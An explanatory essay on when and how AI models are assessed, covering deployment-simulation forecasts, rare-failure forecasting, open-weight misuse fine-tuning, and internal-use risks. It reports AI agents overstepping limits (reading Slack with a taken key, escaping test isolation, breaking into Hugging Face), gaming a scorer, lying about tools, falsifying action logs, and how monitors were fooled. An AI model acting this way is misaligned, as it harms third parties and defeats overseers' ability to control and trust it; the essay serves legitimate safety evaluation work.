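When OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024, it announced a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a visual puzzle test, measured 76% within its usual cost limit and 88% with far more computing power. After o3's release in April 2025, Epoch AI measured about 10% on FrontierMath, and the ARC Prize Foundation measured 53% on its puzzles at o3's medium setting.

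The released o3 was a different model, which OpenAI had tuned for its products, but that explains only part of the gap. The preview had also used more computing power per question, and Epoch AI tested a different selection of FrontierMath problems from OpenAI's. Anyone who judged the April model by the December scores would have overestimated it. Overestimating is usually the safer mistake when assessing how dangerous a model might be, but testing an earlier version can also lead evaluators to underestimate the released model, as it could have when ARC tested early versions of GPT-4.

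The problem has continued with newer models. METR received an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second was the final version. The next day it heard that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally rerun its tests. METR reran them and sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. If the warning had come after publication, METR's published figures might have come from a faulty copy of the model.

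The gap was longer for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released 47 days after METR recorded its observations of an early snapshot on 23 September. METR (2026) found the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to check. METR published the observations with their date and referred readers to its more recent and better-informed assessment of AI research at Anthropic. Readers who saw only the conclusion might have thought METR had tested the released version.

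An assessor can reduce this risk by repeating a few tests on the final version, choosing those where a change would matter most. OpenAI gave METR both the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version. When only an early version is available, the developer can explain what it changed afterwards. Anthropic described the early snapshot in its biology tests as representative of Mythos 5.1, but outsiders cannot verify that.

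### Open-weight models

When only the developer can run a model, assessors test the safeguards that will protect it. With an open-weight model, they have to assume that someone will remove its safeguards, so they need to test what the model could do after others modify it.

Before releasing gpt-oss, its open-weight model, in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst that a skilled and well-equipped misuser could achieve with it. Eric Wallace and colleagues there trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, towards misuse, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they rewarded the model for success on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it as an agent on hacking competitions.

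Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse overall than o3, OpenAI's closed model. But on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, and that the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Two open-weight models already available, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, did about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models, but would not substantially advance them. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. METR (2025) reports that it also gave OpenAI outside advice on the risk assessment and published a summary.

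OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3 because it had already assessed o3 as below its "High" threshold for both biology and cybersecurity. If the misuse-trained gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it should fall below the threshold too. The team could test whether it was weaker, but proving that nobody could make gpt-oss dangerous would have been very hard.

But o3 is a poor guide to how much gpt-oss would add to the risk from misuse. OpenAI could monitor o3 for abuse but can't monitor gpt-oss when people run it privately, so the two models would not have been equally useful to an attacker even if their scores were equal. The open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are a better comparison because an attacker could already have downloaded them.

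The study also measured what one team could do with 2025 training methods and data. Later users can apply better methods to the same weights. A developer can allow for this by requiring a wide gap between the misuse-trained model and the danger threshold. On the laboratory test, the gap between gpt-oss and o3 was just over one point.

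## Forecasting how a new model will behave in use

A model can do well in tests before release and still misbehave once millions of people use it. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap". A developer that already has a model on the market can narrow the gap by taking real conversations with that model and having the new one respond instead. OpenAI has done this for several releases and has published enough of its forecasts to show when they are accurate.

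### Why test scores are a poor guide to everyday behaviour

Some tests don't measure what they are supposed to. Bengio and colleagues point out that models can answer many multiple-choice questions by taking shortcuts, which inflates their scores. Even a sound test of ability may reveal little about behaviour. In one study they describe, fine-tuning language models to sound warm raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points. The errors included promoting conspiracy theories and giving unsafe medical advice. Yet the fine-tuned models scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones. Testers also can't foresee everything users will type. For example, putting a harmful request in the past tense can get round a model's safety training.

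Safety tests are an especially poor guide to how often a model will misbehave in use, because developers deliberately fill them with hard cases. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" come from real conversations in which its models misbehaved. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to 15.9% of the prompts about hate. In ordinary ChatGPT use, 38 of every 100,000 replies broke the rules on hate, a rate about 400 times lower.

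### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, call their alternative deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the released model, cut each one off after a message from the user and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed before.
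4. The researchers add any new faults to their list and fix the instructions that an AI grader will use to recognise each one. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

For example, OpenAI replayed conversations from GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. The grader flagged 198 of every 100,000 replies for lying about tools, meaning misstating what a tool had returned or inventing a result. OpenAI used that rate as its forecast for GPT-5.4.

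The team studied four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4 it tracked 20 categories. Eleven covered forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment and encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task. The forecasts apply to only part of OpenAI's traffic, because the sample left out business customers, outside developers, people who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

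A real user wrote the opening of each simulated conversation, so the model has few clues that it is being tested. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It correctly classified almost all traditional tests.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues first tested whether the simulation could predict which faults would become more or less common. They compared it with the Challenging Prompts on nine kinds of forbidden content, across three changes of model. In 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 (92%) and the Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). For instance, when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, help with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.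 The simulation predicted a fall, but the Challenging Prompts pointed to a rise.

The simulation's advantage is real but smaller than those percentages suggest. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were for extremism, where the prompts could not detect a change because no model had given an unsafe answer to any of them. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of the ten remaining cases and the Challenging Prompts in seven. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 cases, including the small changes, the simulation was right 74% of the time and the Challenging Prompts 59%.

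The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. OpenAI reported a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a fault with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15 per 100,000.

A high correlation between forecast and actual fault rates is easier to achieve than it sounds, because some faults are always far more common than others. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

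Those old rates were a harder baseline to beat. Before seeing the results, the team had predicted that its forecasts would be more accurate on average than simply assuming that nothing would change. It scored each forecast by how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were true. For a forecast rate *p*, and *K* faults in *N* real replies, the score is:

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

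A lower score is better. The simulation scored lower than the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was no better. It scored lower in eight of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Williams and colleagues explain that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while the simulation had errors of its own. The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

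| Fault | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools tripled, which the simulation predicted almost exactly and the assumption of no change would have missed. But the simulation also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose. That one error was enough to make the simulation less accurate on average than the assumption of no change.

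The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall sharply to 1.7 per 100,000, but it tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A developer that relied on the forecast would have thought it had nearly eliminated the fault when the fault was becoming more common. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the current method.

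Calculator hacking had earlier been the method's main success at finding new faults. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team later detected it by running its audit on a simulation of that release, so OpenAI could have caught it before launch. But it was fairly common and the only new fault in the period studied, so this result gives little idea of how often the audit would miss rarer faults.

### Checking forecasts after release

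Unlike most test results, which describe how a model did on a test, a forecast of 198 lies about tools per 100,000 replies can turn out to be false. Outsiders can hold the developer to the forecast if they know when the developer made it.

The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The published results use this second set, which should have been registered before release. The March forecasts, the only ones made entirely before release, did not significantly beat either the Challenging Prompts or the assumption of no change.

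The team also found two mistakes after seeing the results, and each correction made the simulation look worse. The simulation's final forecasts beat those based on Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories, with a *p*-value of 0.047, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Because the corrections came late, Williams and colleagues do not treat that result as confirmation.

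OpenAI has since published forecasts alongside a new model. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicted that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy. It also predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% of replies with GPT-5.5 to 0.07%, a 40% increase. OpenAI judged that this increase did not materially change the model's overall risk. But the company could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much. Keeping a working copy of the old simulation would avoid this problem.

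A forecast that matches the later measurement may still understate the true rate of a fault. The same grader produces both figures, so any misbehaviour it fails to recognise is missing from both. For several kinds of dishonesty, the grader relies on the model's written reasoning to tell what the model intended. If models stop writing down their intentions, forecasts could still match the measured rates while both fall below the true rate.

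### Separating the two sources of error

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people have different conversations with the new model than with the old one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. The model and conversations were the same as in real use, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the environment. They then compared this replay with the replay based on GPT-5.2's conversations. Only the conversations differed, so this comparison measured the effect of using conversations from the older model.

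The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and it has since corrected that software. When OpenAI later replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2. That figure covers only forbidden content, so it doesn't show whether the calculator hacking error remains.

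Changes in conversations mattered less than the team had expected, but they may matter more in other releases, because all the models studied were chatbots from one series, released within about seven months of each other. Rates also drifted while a single model was in use, often by more than they changed between models. Changes to ChatGPT's hidden instructions may explain some of that drift. If they don't, developers should replay only the most recent conversations.

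### Agents that use tools

Replaying a chat is fairly simple because the new model only has to write text. Replaying an agent's work is harder because the agent may run hundreds of commands on files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI therefore uses a second AI model to simulate the tools. When the agent runs a command, this simulator generates a plausible response. The team tested the method on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. It showed another model the real and simulated versions of each task and asked which was real. This judge would be wrong half the time if the simulation were perfect, but it was wrong only 11.6% of the time with the basic simulator. The team then gave the simulator the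 original record of the task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With these additions, the judge was wrong 49.5% of the time.

OpenAI used the method again for its next major model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replaying 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The grader flagged serious misbehaviour, which a reasonable user would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

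Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of that size, but two other things might explain part of it. First, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, so the simulation was less convincing than the earlier chat replays. Leaving out the tasks where either model showed such awareness did not shrink the gap. Second, the grader judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore reflect misbehaviour the grader missed. OpenAI also warns that results from its own staff's tasks do not directly measure safety among outside customers.

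### Forecasting without the developer's data

Only the developer has recent conversations with its own models, so outsiders need a substitute. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users agreed to share them in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers had newer OpenAI models write the final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour in those replies with the rates in ChatGPT.

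The old conversations in WildChat gave better forecasts than their age would suggest. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, these forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, against 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Testing GPT-5.1 on the WildChat conversations revealed calculator hacking at a rate close to the real one, although the model that wrote the original replies did not do this.

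Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning, so the team also graded the replies without it. For the dishonesty categories, the average error rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found a larger problem with faults connected to agents and tools, where errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had no more than two user messages, which makes them very unlike a long coding task.

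An outside assessor could therefore use public chats to compare chatbots or roughly check a developer's forecasts. To assess agents, they would need newer public data that includes long tasks with tools. This approach may work less well for other companies' models, because all the checks against real use involved OpenAI's models and WildChat's conversations were with the models behind ChatGPT.

### Extrapolating to rarer failures

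Replaying conversations can count only the failures that occur in the sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that had not yet appeared. Under the rule of three, described earlier, *n* tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3/*n*. Jones and colleagues learned more from such tests by measuring how close each one came to failing.

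If someone sends a model the same harmful request 10,000 times, it may refuse 9,999 times and comply once. The chance that a particular query produces the unwanted behaviour is called its elicitation probability. Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest values. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large *n* it roughly follows a power law:

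−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

The constants *C* and *k* are estimated from the ten highest-scoring queries in the test. Each time *n* grows tenfold, −log *Q*(*n*) shrinks by a constant factor.

Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. Shrinking it by a third for each further tenfold drop in frequency gives 2.67 for one query in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. Since 10^(−1.78) is about 1.7%, the worst of 100,000 queries should elicit the behavior about once in 60 attempts. In a test of 1,000 queries, the worst would elicit it about once in 10,000 attempts, so the tester would probably not see it.

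Many small probabilities can also add up. If query *i* has elicitation probability *pᵢ* and the model answers each query once, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*)

With 100,000 queries that each have a one-in-100,000 chance of success, this comes to 63%, even though no single query is dangerous by itself.

The researchers tested their forecasts on Claude models from 2024. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, another model wrote 100,000 queries asking how to make it. When the researchers used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, including much smaller tests, the average error was roughly a factor of 50. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell-shaped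 curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter more here than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

Most of these experiments measured the chance that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other wordings. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the team collected full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

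Jones and colleagues also applied the method to misaligned actions. They gave a model 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as a role as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The average error was 14 points when no test had produced a probability above one half, which is when a forecast is most useful. A model may also act differently in a real task than its multiple-choice answers suggest.

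The two methods could work together. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from earlier use, as deployment simulation does. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations likely to go wrong and correcting for the skewed sample.

### Where past conversations stop helping

Data from a released model is most useful for predicting faults that are fairly common and arise in ordinary use, such as the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update. Old conversations are much less useful for predicting other risks.

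People use a more capable model for things they never asked of the old one, so the old conversations contain no examples of those uses. The replay of Codex tasks, for instance, covered ordinary engineering work. UK AISI instead gave Astra very difficult hacking challenges in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they ruled out its use more explicitly. Astra often suspected that the setting was simulated, so it might act differently in a real one. Even so, a replay of everyday coding tasks would be unlikely to create that situation.

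Attackers change their approach when the new model refuses. The user's messages in a replayed conversation are fixed, so they don't reflect this change. Jones and colleagues also assume that later queries resemble those in the test, and the attackers they simulated don't adapt. A forecast from either method could therefore be accurate for ordinary users but far too low for someone determined to break the safeguards.

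OpenAI also does not expect its replays to measure very rare failures, those that happen less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, but it would happen about 100 times a day on a service with a billion daily conversations. Jones and colleagues can extend a forecast beyond the sample, but they checked theirs only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test. They think the method would work at larger scales, but confirming this would take millions or billions of queries.

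Long tasks create a different problem because the new model writes only the last reply in a conversation that an older model has already steered. The simulation therefore omits the new model's own early mistakes and the user's reactions to them. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns of a chat. But an agent that works alone for days has far more chances to diverge from what the older model did.

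## Assessing models used inside the company before release

Developers usually run pre-release assessments in the last days or weeks before the public gets a model. By then, their own staff may have been using that model, or a stronger one, for some time. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton estimated from a METR chart that between late February and late September 2026, the models open to most Anthropic staff scored on average about 5 points higher on the company's capability index than its public models. At Anthropic's older rate of progress, that is a lead of more than four months.

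### The case that release day is too late

Car makers crash-test a new model before they sell it, and drug companies run clinical trials, because the main danger is to the customer. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that powerful AI is different, because a developer can endanger the public just by possessing a model or using it in-house. It described three ways this could happen:

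- Someone steals the weights. Testing the model before release does little to prevent this. A developer can end the risks from staff or customers by withdrawing the model, but a thief can still take the weights for as long as the developer keeps them.
- Staff misuse the model. A few people with secret access to a very capable system could use it for their own ends.
- The model pursues goals that nobody intended. An agent at work inside the company might sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers or persuade people to help it. Some of this could happen while the model is still in training.

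METR pointed out that society already requires strict security from people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology, long before anyone uses the results. It also objected to secrecy, because if a developer announces a model only on the day of release, the public has already borne some of the risk without knowing.

METR said that testing before release is probably necessary and can prevent many harms by outsiders, such as cybercrime through a developer's service. It also wanted more work on measures that developers had neglected. It said they should forecast a model's capabilities before training it and test for dangerous ones before staff use it widely, if not earlier. They should also secure the weights, monitor internal use and protect whistleblowers better.

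In 2025, METR reasoned about what could happen, without a real case of any of the three harms. By July 2026, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, was making a stronger claim, writing on X that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). This claim is too strong for misuse by outsiders, because most of them can't use a model until its release. It is easier to defend for harm by the model itself, and two investigations in 2026 produced evidence about that kind of harm.

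### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The first was a pilot that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published the results in May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and shared private information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, agreed with each on which private facts could be made public, and then wrote one public report on the industry.

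METR assessed the companies instead of a single model because the same model can be much more dangerous in a company that monitors it badly. It designed the exercise so that it could be repeated at intervals, regardless of when models are released.

The report asks whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR divided the evidence as a detective might, into means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises what it found:

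- Means: agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, provided that progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.
- Motive: on hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish, or to seem to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.
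- Opportunity: the companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving model and managed to disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors could not see the researcher's notes. A model has to do its hard thinking in writing, where monitors can read it, so METR thought that current models would find this very difficult.

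METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier arrangements. But METR acknowledged that the pilot did not hold companies robustly to account. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave without an announcement, so readers can't tell whether any did. Companies could also remove or anonymise private details. METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to the conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR sent the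 companies a draft a week before publication to give them notice, and made minor edits in response.

METR also depends on good relations with the companies, and said that this had affected its judgement calls. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions. Because the pressure was to be lenient, readers have more reason to trust the report's worrying findings than its reassuring ones.

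### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on several models with some safeguards switched off. Agents in these tests got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on Sol also took part.

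The warning signs began two months earlier, while OpenAI was still training new research models. A technical report by OpenAI gives the sequence:

- 12 May: in a training run, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a file.
- Late May: an OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules.
- 27 June: a security tool flags unusual activity. Staff trace it to a cybersecurity test and advise that the test need not stop.
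- 5 July: staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service. They close the routes they know of, and the tests resume two days later.
- 11–13 July: agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- 19 July: another alert leads OpenAI to investigate. It connects the activity to Hugging Face the next day and makes its involvement public on 21 July.

The leaders who responded to the alert of 5 July did not realise that agents had been communicating, although a team elsewhere in the company had seen them doing so in May. An assessor would have had to examine how OpenAI passed on warnings, because testing the model harder would not have corrected that failure.

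Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argued that tests of a final version could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. OpenAI did not intend to release the main model, so no assessment tied to its release would have taken place.

Testing an ordinary product could also have been falsely reassuring. OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model would compromise computer systems during these cybersecurity tests could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. Customers would have had those protections, but the agents inside OpenAI ran without them.

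Even so, release testing had provided a hint. In June, METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated an unusual amount, and the July attack grew out of attempts to cheat. But Sol's test scores could not have shown how well OpenAI isolated and monitored its other models.

### What METR's investigation found

OpenAI invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour while its own investigation was still under way. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, where they left more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

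The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the automated scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it. Many agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers by cheating. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answers too, but OpenAI's version did not, and the attack did not improve their scores.

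Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but joined in anyway. OpenAI also found a few that refused. Neither account describes agents seeking lasting power, which fits METR's earlier finding about motive. The danger arose because agents persisted at a badly designed task, and it grew because hundreds of them cooperated.

METR found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All the falsification it saw was on a small scale, but it is still worrying because assessors use such transcripts to decide whether a model has cheated.

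METR's account mainly covers 7–13 July. The signs during training, the same agents' later compromise of OpenAI and the company's planned remedies were outside its scope. The transcripts were so long that METR had to rely on AI agents it called "often-unreliable" for much of the analysis. OpenAI could remove private information, though METR judged that every removal important to its conclusions had been mentioned. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It also worried that such a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and said that this had influenced some editing choices.

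### Risks of the tests themselves

OpenAI began these tests to learn which safeguards its models needed, but the tests led to the harm. More capable models can do more damage when testers switch off the models' safeguards.

Other testers have had similar trouble. OpenAI reported that models had gone beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests at two of its outside testing partners. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR said that Anthropic has also reported agents escaping their isolated test environments to cheat on tasks. Testing a model earlier or more often therefore creates more chances for accidents unless the developer contains and monitors the tests as carefully as real use.

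OpenAI's most obvious gap was monitoring. The company already used AI monitors to read models' reasoning in many large training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its August monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors with hindsight. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, better isolation and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

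The law may not require developers to report such accidents. Küsters writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this one probably falls outside the reporting rules of the EU's AI Act, which exempts testing before a product reaches the market.

### Five moments for an assessment

In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo Research lists four claims a developer must be able to make with confidence about models that might subvert the controls on themselves or on their successors: training did not reward subversion, strong tests found no tendency towards it, no model attempted it during internal use, and staff would notice if a model reasoned about it. The evidence for these claims comes from different stages of development, which is partly why the timing of assessments matters, and no single assessment can establish all four.

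| Moment | What it can catch | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Plans for a model that the developer could not secure or control | Anything the forecast gets wrong, especially behaviour | Delay to a major project because of a forecast |
| During training | Faulty rewards, and misbehaviour that later training might hide | Problems that appear only in real work | Outsiders see the developer's most valuable secrets |
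| Before internal use | Dangerous abilities, before agents get access to real systems | Harm during training or testing | Staff wait for a better model |
| At fixed intervals | Weak monitoring and slow responses across the company | Models that arrive between assessments | Regular work for both sides, even when little has changed |
| Before release | Likely misuse by customers, and weak product safeguards | Earlier harm, and models never meant for release | A later release or a hurried test |

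Only an assessment before training comes early enough to prevent theft of the finished weights, because they don't exist yet. It has to rely on forecasts, which gave little warning of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Smaller training runs can supply better evidence. After the break-in, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and used smaller runs to check its models' behaviour and its safeguards. OpenAI described the cost and the delay to its research as significant.

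The argument for assessing models during training is that they may later learn to hide their scheming. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) reasons that a scheming model can escape detection in its final version only if it chooses well when to misbehave and its developers can't understand its reasoning. An earlier checkpoint might still misbehave clumsily or write down its intentions plainly. Apollo Research is very uncertain about this but thinks scheming is probably easier to detect during training.

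It proposes three levels of access. Assessors could run tests on a series of checkpoints, inspect the training data and rewards, or review the developer's record of what it changed when something went wrong. That record can reveal a problem that no single checkpoint would. For example, a developer that notices alarming reasoning in a model might train it on examples of nicer reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but doing it repeatedly may teach the model to conceal what it is thinking.

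The Hugging Face case gives this proposal some support. OpenAI looked back at a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that forbidden probing of its systems and unauthorised communication had both become more common as training went on, but by then it knew what to look for. Apollo Research, which intends to carry out such assessments, admits that nobody yet knows how to test properly for scheming as it emerges, even with perfect access.

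*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a waiting period before internal use. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint's weights with an auditor. For a set number of days afterwards, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, staff could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The developer could keep training it in the meantime, because a ban on further training would encourage developers to set aside fewer checkpoints for testing. The rule would give testers time to find faults before agents start real work, but it would not have stopped the July break-in, which happened during the kind of testing the rule allows.

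Assessments at fixed intervals suit questions about the company, such as whether its monitors cover every use of its models. METR considers this approach much more promising for misalignment than assessing one model at its release. But the results can go out of date quickly. In METR's pilot, the assessment window closed in mid-March, and METR published in May. In May and June, OpenAI began the training runs that produced the main model in the break-in, so METR could not have examined it. UK AISI suggested testing after significant changes instead, which would avoid needless work but requires someone to notice each change.

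The period just before release is still the best time to test the product's own safeguards, because the product is nearly finished. It is also when the developer is in the greatest hurry. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of the weeks they used to get. They often share one connection to the model and soon reach its usage limits.

### Fast-changing versions and the burden of constant assessment

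One objection to earlier assessment is that early versions change too quickly for the results to mean much. Further training may remove a fault that an assessor has just reported or introduce one that nobody has tested for. Apollo Research partly agrees, saying that when ordinary faults such as ignoring instructions increase and later decrease, this is a weaker sign of hidden scheming than the same pattern in power-seeking or attempts to game the training. Assessors can therefore concentrate on a few tendencies whose disappearance would itself be suspicious.

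The objection is weaker still for internal use. If staff have given a checkpoint access to the company's code, its behaviour matters whether or not it resembles the version customers will get. The problem does matter for a waiting period, though. If the clock starts at the first checkpoint, the developer can spend the period testing a much weaker model. If it starts at the final one, every late change causes another delay. annawang therefore mentions a third option, starting from any checkpoint similar enough to the one staff will use, though someone would have to decide what counts as similar enough.

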